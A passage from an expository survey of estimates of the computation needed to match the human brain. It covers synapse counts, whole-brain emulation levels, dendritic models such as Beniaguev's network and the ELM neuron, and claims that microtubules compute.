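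Moravec did not dispute the numbers, but replied that counting switching events is a poor way to measure computation, because the amount of switching needed to produce a given result depends greatly on the system's structure. A slow, shallow network may need a great many events to do what a fast serial processor does in a few steps.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain has 10^14 connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he explained the rate by a reset time of five milliseconds. A reset time limits how often a connection can act, so his total assumes that every connection always works at its maximum rate. For a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal arriving at a connection, to cover interactions among signals within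 dendrites, and got an upper estimate of 10^19 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's functional estimates were lower than his estimate from counting synapses. Lloyd Watts's model of how the brain locates sounds implied 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. A simulation at the University of Texas used 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. That is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. If Kurzweil had used Carlsmith's firing rates, his estimate from counting synapses would have been 10^13 to 10^14, and the apparent gap between his two methods would have largely disappeared.

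*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint on how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy supply could support, uses a higher figure. It gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and adopts 10^16. It attributes the low end to counting spikes that cross synapses, and the rest of the range to dendrites, slower chemical signals and glia. With Carlsmith's inputs, however, counting one operation for each spike arriving at a synapse only just reaches 10^15.

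### What goes on inside the cell

A neuron contains a lot of chemistry that none of these calculations includes. Carlsmith leaves most of it out under his rule that only the signals between cells matter, an idea he first heard from the AI researcher Dario Amodei. The argument for the rule is that if a program replaced one neuron, and received and sent the same signals at the same times, the neighbouring cells would react exactly as before, and so would the cells beyond them. If programs can replace every cell involved in a task this way, together they will perform the task, regardless of what else happened inside the original cells.

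The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that the replacement program would be small. Working out a short answer to a short question can take a great deal of computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a number about 800 bits long whose prime factors took around 900 years of processor time to find. He roughly estimates that a neuron may receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, so limits on input and output don't by themselves rule out heavy computation in between. Neurons presumably don't factorise large numbers, but only studying them can settle how complicated their work is.

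Carlsmith therefore estimates separately the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. This computation can be significant even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because his synapse estimate counts only the moments when a spike arrives, while a typical simulation recalculates each neuron's state hundreds or thousands of times per second, whether or not anything has happened.

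The estimate depends on how each neuron is modeled. With 10^11 neurons, a simple threshold function that takes one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds comes to 10^13 FLOP/s. Eugene Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of charged atoms through the neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.

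Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and he uses it for his high estimate. Simpler models have predicted between 60 and 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex. But experimenters measured this in a dish by injecting current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, where any hidden complexity is most likely to be.

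A circuit of about 30 neurons drives the stomach muscles of crabs and related animals. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of it and found that very different cell properties could produce almost the same rhythm, so exact biological detail seems unnecessary for that task. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out to Carlsmith that the real neurons also move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models fail to do.

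The estimate also has to include the computing the brain does to learn. Much learning is slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared and disappeared over two weeks. The standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computing needed for each run. Several of Carlsmith's experts thought learning would add a similar amount in the brain, though one more elaborate model of synapses might multiply the computing by as much as 30. Lennie's work also suggests a modest figure, because ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. But this supports a factor of two only if energy use is a fair guide to the amount of computing.

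### Carlsmith's conclusions

Carlsmith considers it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's task performance. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent, based partly on physical limits that follow from the brain's energy use. These estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

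The probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence. He found the considerations pointing to lower numbers stronger than those pointing to higher ones, though he noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is required.

His choice of experts may also have pushed the numbers down. He interviewed people with relevant expertise who were willing to discuss the subject, some of them recommended by other interviewees, and made no rigorous attempt to find a representative sample. He thought that such factors plausibly go with sympathy for lower estimates of the computing power required. A neuroscientist who believes that the brain is too complicated for this kind of arithmetic has little reason to agree to an interview. Several interviewees also admitted that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut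 feeling, the tradition a person trained in, or a wish for one's own research to be important and feasible.

Moravec's figure of 10^14 is a tenth of what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. That gap is small in a range that covers four orders of magnitude, so the two estimates do not really conflict. But someone who accepted all of Carlsmith's conclusions could still believe that a computer needs a thousand times Moravec's figure.

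### How the cost rises with detail

Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of whole brain emulation concerned a more demanding goal, and the researchers did not try to pick a single answer. They listed the levels of detail at which one might copy a brain and estimated the computing needed to run each in real time. Carlsmith reports these figures from their list:

| What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s |
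|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| The small molecules that take part in the cell's chemistry | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Each estimate is roughly the number of parts to track, times the operations needed to update each part, times the updates per second. Modeling the brain in finer detail increases the number of parts. It usually also increases the updates per second, because smaller parts change faster and the program must advance in shorter time steps to follow them.

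The estimates are very rough. For individual spikes, Carlsmith tried the formula with 10^15 things, 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the figure in the table. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for trying to simulate brain tissue in detail, has estimated that a molecular simulation of the human brain would need 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, many orders of magnitude below the last row.

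The row for individual spikes is also far above Carlsmith's synapse budget, and much of the difference comes from how the program works. A program that updates all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. If the average synapse receives one spike per second, 999 of every 1,000 updates occur when no spike has arrived. In a 2009 simulation, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

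Sandberg and Bostrom reported an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation. The consensus was that an emulation would need to model the brain at a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and the cell's small molecules, which would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The attendees were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, and a range spanning a factor of ten million shows little agreement.

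### Large brain simulations

Researchers have since made progress with small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that include a simulated body now reproduce some of its behaviours. Models of the entire fruit fly brain, built from its wiring diagram, have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. A single graphics processor, the type of chip that most AI programs run on, can simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

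For a mouse, they estimate that simulating each neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The range covers models that treat the neuron as a single point and models that divide it into five compartments. The whole mouse brain comes to about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. Moravec's estimate for a human brain was also 10^14 FLOP/s. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips is fast enough to run the mouse model, but it holds only 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take about four to seven of them.

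If each neuron took the same amount of computation, simulating a human brain of 86 billion neurons would require between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, several hundred to a few thousand times Moravec's estimate. It would also require 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, as much as thousands of such chips hold. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power.

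Teams have used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but with simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues class these runs as feasibility tests. They also scored published brain models on ten aspects of realism, and no model did well on all ten.

The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the reconstruction of only 104 neurons. Anyone who simulates a whole human brain must therefore fill in nearly all the connections by statistical rules or guesswork. Such a simulation can show that a machine is able to update that many neurons, but not whether the computing involved is enough for human abilities, because nobody expects a brain with made-up wiring to have those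 abilities.

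## The case that a single neuron computes far more than assumed

Counting one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse treats a neuron as little more than a running total with a threshold. Modellers call this a point neuron because it treats all the inputs as if they arrived in one place. In a real neuron, inputs arrive at thousands of places on a branching tree. If the branches do their own calculations before signals reach the cell body, one operation per spike could be far too few.

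The largest whole-brain estimates derived from this idea are around 10^21 FLOP/s, ten million times Moravec's. The argument applies directly to the estimates based on synapses, which are among the best support for his figure. Moravec could answer that his own method compared programs with whole tissue, so he didn't need to assume anything about single neurons.

### How dendrites combine their inputs

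A point neuron adds its inputs, so two equal inputs always have twice the effect of one. On a dendrite, their combined effect can be more or less than double, depending on where and when they arrive.

It can be smaller because neighbouring synapses interfere with each other. When an excitatory synapse (one that pushes the neuron towards firing) opens its channels, the current flowing in is roughly proportional to how far the local voltage is below zero. At rest the voltage is about −70 millivolts. If a neighbour has already raised it to −50, the second synapse delivers only 50/70, or about 70 per cent, of the current it would deliver alone. Synapses on separate branches interfere much less, because a voltage change fades as it spreads along a dendrite.

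The combined effect can be larger mainly because of NMDA receptors. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release the chemical glutamate, which acts on two main types of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them and close again within milliseconds. NMDA receptors also need glutamate, but at the resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks their channel, and it leaves only if other inputs have already raised the voltage. Current then flows through the channel, which raises the voltage further and unblocks more NMDA receptors nearby. If enough synapses are active close together, this feedback produces a large local pulse, called an NMDA spike, that lasts for tens of milliseconds or more.

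NMDA receptors make a dendrite sensitive to coincident inputs. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (2022) describes a simulated neuron that received two excitatory inputs, each too weak alone to make it fire. When the inputs arrived close together in time, the NMDA receptors boosted the combined response enough to produce a spike.

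Other channels in the dendrites produce other kinds of spike. According to *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a 2018 modelling study, the NMDA spikes of pyramidal cells stay within single outlying branches, while calcium spikes spread more widely through the tuft, the cluster of branches at the far end of the cell's longest dendrite. Most neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, so these effects are unlikely to be limited to a few unusual cells.

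Dendritic spikes also seem to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites recordings by Moore and colleagues (2017) in which dendrites produced five times as many spikes as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as many while the animals explored. Moore's team thought dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. If so, the spikes presumably do something useful, because brains have little energy to spare.

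### A neuron as a small network

In *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network* (2003), Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel measured how much the branches matter. They activated synapses on a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron in many different patterns, spread unevenly over its branches, and recorded how fast the neuron fired. Then they tried to predict the firing rate with much simpler formulas.

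The simplest is a point neuron, which puts the sum of all the inputs through a single curve. The alternative gives each branch a curve of its own:

firing rate = *g*(*a*₁*s*(*x*₁) + *a*₂*s*(*x*₂) + … + *a*ₙ*s*(*x*ₙ))

Here *x*₁ is the total input to the first branch, *s* is an S-shaped curve that stays low for weak input and levels off for strong input, *a*₁ is the weight of that branch, and *g* is the curve for the cell body. This is the formula for a two-layer artificial neural network, with the branches as the first layer and the cell body as the second.

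Suppose that a branch responds strongly only when ten of its synapses are active. Ten active synapses on one branch then have a large effect, while ten spread across different branches have almost none. A point neuron responds the same way to both patterns if the weights are equal. So a real neuron can distinguish patterns that a point neuron can't, and it could learn new ones by rearranging its synapses as well as by changing their strengths.

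In Carlsmith's summary of the results, the one-layer formula, which treats the neuron as a point, already explained 82 per cent of the variation in firing rate. The two-layer formula, which includes the branches, explained 94 per cent, accounting for two-thirds of the variation that the one-layer formula missed.

### A dendrite that computes exclusive-or

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded a previously undescribed kind of calcium spike from dendrites in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. An ordinary spike is all or nothing. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, these spikes were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and shrank when it was stronger.

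A dendrite with this property can compute exclusive-or, a logical function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is on. No point neuron can compute this function, which is why it is a famous example in the history of neural networks. Suppose inputs *A* and *B* have weights *a* and *b*, and the neuron fires when the total weight of the inputs that are on reaches a threshold *t*. The neuron must not fire when neither input is on, so *t* must be above zero. It must fire for *A* alone and for *B* alone, so *a* and *b* must each be at least *t*. But then *a* + *b* is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the neuron also fires when both are on.

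The dendrite avoids this because its response falls again as the input grows. The following table shows how, using made-up numbers. One active input produces a full-sized calcium spike of 1, two produce a reduced spike of 0.3, and the cell fires if the spike is at least 0.5.

| *A* | *B* | Total input | Size of dendritic spike | Cell fires? | *A* exclusive-or *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | no | false |
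| on | off | 1 | 1 | yes | true |
| off | on | 1 | 1 | yes | true |
| on | on | 2 | 0.3 | no | false |

Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the exclusive-or in a computer model based on their recordings. Experiments on slices of tissue can't show how often the dendrites of a working brain receive inputs of the right strength.

The finding's implications for computing power are also easy to overstate. An artificial network can compute exclusive-or with three simple units, and a program can calculate a curve that rises and then falls in a few operations. Gidon's dendrites are therefore good evidence that one neuron can do the work of several point neurons. The computation needed to simulate a neuron would rise by many powers of ten only if something in the neuron were much harder to calculate than these functions.

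### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, 2021) provides the strongest evidence of that kind. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to reproduce a neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict its behaviour millisecond by millisecond with an artificial neural network, and used the size of the network they needed to measure the neuron's complexity.

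The neuron was a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. It received random spikes on 1,278 input channels, and the artificial network had to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer gave poor results, even when they were deep and wide. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. At each time step, this kind of network passes a stretch of recent input through its layers.

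Carlsmith reports that the network's voltage predictions were typically within 0.71 millivolts and explained 94.6 per cent of the variance. For spikes, the network scored an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the chance that the network rated a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the neuron fired than in a randomly chosen one when it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

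Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, leaving only the faster AMPA receptors for excitation. A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) of 128 units could then reproduce the neuron's output. The neuron still had its branching tree and other channels, but these didn't require a deep network, so most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors.

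The network's seven-layer depth is less meaningful than the rest of the result. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a study that trained a similar network for comparison, notes that Beniaguev's networks were already close to their maximum accuracy with four layers. The study's own four-layer network had 31 million adjustable parameters, compared with 9.2 million in Beniaguev's seven-layer network, mainly because the study's network worked in steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of one. The size of such a network therefore depends on the modeller's choices as well as on the neuron.

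Segev's group has since applied the method to human neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, published the networks they had trained for the comparison. PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition* describes the sample as 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells from various depths of the cortex, all of them digital models built from three-dimensional reconstructions. The researchers trained a network of the same fixed size, three layers with 128 channels each, to imitate every cell. They turned its AUC into what they call a Functional Complexity Index:

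index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is 2, so an AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, an AUC of 0.99 gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. A higher index means the network imitated the cell less accurately.

Human neurons were harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, attributes this to the larger surface and more complicated branching of human dendrites, and to NMDA receptors whose response rises more steeply with voltage. If so, the rat neuron in the 2021 study may understate the complexity of a human one. The index doesn't show by how much, because it measures the errors of a network of fixed size, not the number of operations an accurate model would need.

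### From one neuron to the whole brain

Carlsmith converted Beniaguev's seven-layer network into a figure for the brain. The network's basic step is to multiply a number by a weight and add the result to a total, which counts as two FLOPs. For each simulated millisecond the network needs:

- in the first layer, 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-adds
- in the other six layers, 6 × 128 channels × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 3.4 million multiply-adds

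The total is about 9.2 million, which Carlsmith rounds up to 10 million. The rest of the calculation is:

- 10 million multiply-adds × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 milliseconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron
- 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain

This is 20 million times Moravec's estimate, and the true figure could be higher. A real neuron may be more complicated than the simulated one, and the calculation leaves out learning and all signals other than spikes.

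The last multiplication overstates the total, however, because it treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have about four short dendrites and 15 inputs each. Imitating one of them would not require a network with 1,278 input channels. If the figure of 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron applied only to the cortex, the total would be about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is still enormous but a sixth of the original figure.

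The AI researcher Tim Dettmers had reached almost the same total by another route in a blog post of 2015. He compared a neuron with a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Dendritic spikes can start in any branch, so he gave each branch its own place in the filter. He also gave each filter five time steps, because people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object consciously, or roughly two to six frames of ordinary video. The filter sizes were then:

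- for a granule cell, 3 branches × 4 dendrites × 5 time steps = 60 weights
- for a Purkinje cell, 10 branches × 1,000 dendrites × 5 time steps = 50,000 weights

Purkinje cells, the very large neurons of the cerebellum, each receive the granule cells' output through about 100,000 synapses. Dettmers believed the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing, so he built the estimate around these two cell types. His total was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, an average of 1.25 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each of 86 billion neurons.

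That is surprisingly close to Carlsmith's 2 × 10^10 per neuron, but the two calculations have too little in common for one to be a check on the other.

 One of them rests on cells that the other barely considers.

Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because he had left out signals that travel back into the dendrites, the chemistry inside the cell, changes in gene activity, and glia. But it is a lower bound only if a computer has to work the way he described. He noted that simple methods of solving the equations for electrical flow in neurons are very efficient and reproduce real activity well enough. He chose convolution instead because researchers can train a convolutional network to store something meaningful. Convolution takes far more computing, which accounts for part of his total.

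Kurzweil's allowance for dendrites, 1,000 calculations for each signal that arrives at a connection, was more modest:

10^16 events per second × 1,000 calculations = 10^19 calculations per second

The 1,000 was an allowance, not a measurement. Multiplying the same allowance by the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second that Carlsmith thinks reach the brain's synapses gives 10^16 to 10^18.

### Smaller models that do the same job

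A network that imitates a neuron shows how much computing is enough, but not how much is necessary, because a smaller network might also work. Beniaguev and colleagues described their measure as an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. They thought a much smaller network might exist and released their data so that others could look for one.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. They suspected that the convolutional network was large because its design was a poor fit for the task. The network has no memory, so every millisecond it has to recompute the neuron's state from a long stretch of past input. A real neuron carries its state forward in its voltage and in the concentrations of various molecules.

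Their model, the ELM neuron, does something similar. It keeps a short list of numbers, called memory units, each of which decays at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the latest inputs and the current memory to calculate how to update the memory. The model then calculates the voltage and the chance of a spike from the updated list. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs of neighbouring synapses, as if they were on one stretch of dendrite, and passes only these sums to the network.

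Spieler and colleagues trained the models on Beniaguev's data and used his standard for a good enough prediction, an AUC of 0.991. The smallest model they report meeting that standard had 15 memory units and 45 overlapping groups of 65 synapses.

| Model | Parameters | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron with a decaying voltage | 1,280 | 0.9117 |
| ELM with one memory unit and plain addition of inputs | 1,286 | 0.9255 |
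| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.9911 |

The Branch-ELM does as well as the seven-layer network with about a 1,700th of the parameters. The point neuron does much worse than either, and the scores make the gap look smaller than it is. If a neuron fires once in a second, 999 milliseconds are silent. At an AUC of 0.9117, the model ranks an average of about 88 of those silent milliseconds as more likely to contain a spike than the one that does. At an AUC of 0.9915, the average is eight or nine.

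Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 memory units for accurate predictions, and accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the hidden layer, so the simulated neuron does more than take a weighted sum. The position of synapses on the tree also matters, because the Branch-ELM became less accurate when its groups of synapses no longer matched real neighbours. Even so, a fairly small model was enough, since it could simply add the inputs within each stretch of dendrite and needed only a few thousand parameters for the rest.

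The saving carries over to the whole brain. If each parameter takes part in one multiply-add per millisecond, the smallest Branch-ELM needs

5,329 × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 milliseconds ≈ 10^7 FLOP/s

For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 1/2,000 of the figure from the seven-layer network but still 10,000 times Moravec's estimate and ten times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. More than half of the parameters are synaptic weights, so a program that skipped synapses with no incoming spike could save about half of the computation, but the total would still be above both estimates.

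The index in the 2026 comparison of human and rat neurons measures how badly a convolutional network models each neuron, but Spieler and colleagues showed that such a network can struggle with a neuron that a better-designed model handles easily. Human neurons may still need more computing than rat neurons, but training compact models on the same 24 cells would be a fairer test.

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Most of what they do seems to be adding up some of the neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Because the dendrites form a tree whose branches only merge on the way to the cell body, there can't be more of these sums than there are inputs.

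Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting one FLOP for each addition and a generous ten for each curve. A point neuron needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. With ten dendritic sub-units of 100 inputs each, the dendrites need 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs and the cell body needs another 10 + 10 = 20, for a total of 1,120. Each sub-unit adds only 11 FLOPs. Even with as many sub-units as inputs, the total would rise by a factor of about 11.

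Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison assumes the point neuron handles every input at every time step. If a program instead computes only when a spike arrives, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second needs about one addition per millisecond. Recalculating a hundred sub-units every millisecond would take 1,100 FLOPs, roughly a thousand times as many. The tree limits how much computation dendrites add, but that amount isn't negligible when synapses are counted by the method that gives the fewest operations.

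A hundred sub-units per neuron would take 100 × 11 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Several of Carlsmith's experts thought that a few sub-units would probably be enough, and one recalled estimates of around five from Bartlett Mel, a co-author of the 2003 study. Five would take 5.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Another expert, Shaul Druckmann, was not convinced by this kind of argument.

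| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 10^7 | 10^18 |
| 100 dendritic sub-units | 1.1 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Five dendritic sub-units | 5.5 × 10^4 | 5.5 × 10^15 |

The last two rows assume that so few sub-units are enough, whereas the first two models have passed Beniaguev's test.

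### What a neuron can do and what brains use

Beniaguev's test may require more precision than a brain needs. A model must predict the timing of individual spikes to the millisecond, and neuroscientists disagree about how often such timing matters. Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain, though not all, the firing rate is enough. Brains tolerate noise that shifts the timing of spikes, which is hard to explain if everything depends on exact timing. A model that had to get only the rate right could be simpler and update less often.

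The inputs in the test were also random, and some dendritic effects occur only with particular input patterns. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 the kind of input it might receive in a living animal. According to Carlsmith's summary, a model that simply added the inputs and applied one curve to the total predicted the cell's voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy. Some of the active channels in dendrites may even make the neuron behave more like a point neuron, by boosting distant inputs that would otherwise fade before they reached the cell body.

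In other cases, dendrites do something that is complicated for a cell but easy for a computer. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump out of the way of approaching objects. Researchers think its dendrites and cell body use their electrical behaviour to compute logarithms, add and multiply. A program could do the same arithmetic directly, without simulating the dendrites.

It is also a mistake to credit a neuron with all the abilities of the network that imitates it. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but the hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which was to teach a living pyramidal neuron a task that their seven-layer network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for their view, but Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that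 a single neuron could do it.

Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), the press release for the study of human neurons, suggests that engineers might build AI from units as powerful as biological neurons. Spieler and colleagues had already tested single ELM neurons on difficult tasks. In one, the model received a 128-by-128-pixel image one pixel at a time and had to determine whether a path connected two dots. A single ELM neuron was right 77 per cent of the time, while a standard transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, failed to learn the task.

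However, that neuron had 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, many more than the model needed to imitate a pyramidal cell. On an easier version of the task with smaller images, an ELM neuron with ten memory units was right only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most researchers also consider the training method biologically implausible. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions about what real neurons can learn.

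One argument that brains use their neurons' full capacity comes from evolution. Dettmers argues that natural selection most strongly optimises whatever uses the most of an animal's energy, so a brain is unlikely to contain energy-hungry machinery that does nothing. Two of Carlsmith's experts drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. They would not expect elaborate computing inside each cell, because the earliest neurons probably did very simple things and natural selection tends to recombine existing parts. They also thought that human neurons look much like those of simple animals, though the recent comparisons with rats weaken that point somewhat. Even if Dettmers's argument is right, it concerns what a brain gains from its dendrites and does not establish how many operations a computer would need to get the same benefit.

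All the network sizes in this debate are for networks that imitate simulated neurons, and Druckmann doubted that such simulations capture everything a real neuron does. If the simulations leave out something important, a network that copied one perfectly would still need more computing to match the real cell. The simulations are hard to check against real cells. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that neuroscientists had no reliable way to measure how a real neuron responds to a chosen pattern of inputs across its dendrites. They could activate individual synapses in a slice of tissue, even several in sequence, but not thousands at once in a working brain.

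## The case that molecules inside neurons compute

The estimates based on dendrites count only a neuron's electrical activity as computation. Some researchers believe that proteins inside the cell do much more computing. In the 1998 peer commentary to which Hanson contributed, Paul Hughes told Moravec that protein structures called microtubules could raise his figure by at least a factor of 100. Moravec replied that his comparison with the whole retina already allowed for every relevant mechanism. Other writers have proposed totals between a billion and a hundred trillion times his.

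The idea that molecules inside neurons compute covers two claims. The first is that proteins do ordinary computation on a vast scale. If so, a computer would need far more operations per second than Moravec thought. The second is that proteins do quantum computation, which ordinary chips could not reproduce efficiently. Evidence for either claim does little to support the other.

### Counting proteins

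Microtubules are hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres across. They form part of a cell's internal scaffolding, and the cell moves materials along them. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, whose basic unit is a pair of molecules (a dimer) about 8 nanometres long.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, has argued since the 1980s that each tubulin can act like a bit in a computer, switching states under the influence of its neighbours. In an interview for Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he gave this arithmetic:

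- 10^8 tubulins × 10^7 switches per second = 10^15 operations per second for one neuron
- 10^15 × 10^11 neurons = 10^26 operations per second for the brain

This is a trillion times Moravec's estimate, and Hameroff pointed out that it involves no quantum effects. But the number of tubulins per neuron and their switching rate are both uncertain. Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, used 10^9 tubulins per neuron and got 10^27, while a paper he co-wrote in 2002 implies only 10^7 tubulins per neuron. He offered the switching rate of ten million per second as an example, and took it from the physicist Herbert Fröhlich's theory of how charges in proteins might oscillate in step, not from observations of tubulins processing anything.

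The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) reached a still higher total in a workshop lecture. He gave each tubulin dimer 32 possible states: four from two charged tails that can each stand up or lie down, times four from electrons that hop between sites, times two from the energy-carrying molecule GTP. A medium-sized microtubule has 1,250 rings of 13 dimers. He put its capacity at about 100 kilobytes, which he scaled up to a gigabyte per neuron and 10^19 bytes for ten billion neurons. With a change of state about every nanosecond, he arrived at 10^28 "flops".

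But 32 states amount to only five bits, so 16,250 dimers hold about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. His neuron count is also too low, by a factor of nearly nine, and the two errors almost cancel. More seriously, he counted every change in a byte as a floating-point operation, even though a protein tail that moves up and down does not add or multiply numbers.

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, the philosopher Thagard (2002) counted proteins of every kind. He multiplied the number in a typical cell, about a billion, by 100 billion neurons and gave the result as 10^17. He then supposed that a neuron that secretes hormones might influence a million others, and multiplied again to get 10^23 calculations per second. The first product is actually 10^20, so his method gives 10^26, which matches Hameroff's figure only by coincidence. The calculation also leaves out how fast proteins act,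 so it can't yield a speed. Thagard admitted that he didn't know how to estimate the reach of hormones and that counting each protein as a processor might not be legitimate.

### Whether the state changes carry information

A gram of water contains about 3 × 10^22 molecules, and each collides with its neighbours at least 10^13 times a second. If every change in a molecule's state counted as an operation, the water would perform more than 10^35 operations per second, billions of times Hameroff's figure for a brain. Nobody would try to match that with a computer, because the collisions don't contribute to any task.

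Tubulin's state changes would matter for Moravec's question only if signals from other neurons set them and the results altered what the neuron did next. Hameroff and his colleagues simulated grids of tubulins in which each one's state depended on its neighbours', and found that patterns on the grid could perform computations. This shows what tubulins could do if they followed the simulation's rules. Hameroff, Craddock and Tuszynski (2010) proposed that signals might reach tubulins through CaMKII, an enzyme involved in learning, which might attach phosphate groups to six tubulins at a time, writing six bits. That idea is testable, but it describes a form of memory, which doesn't require tubulins to switch ten million times a second.

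The proposed rate is also strangely high for the amount of input. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets 10,000 spikes per second. At 10^15 switches per second, its microtubules would switch 100 billion times for every spike. A cell could in principle do that much work on each input, but none of these calculations includes a task that would require it.

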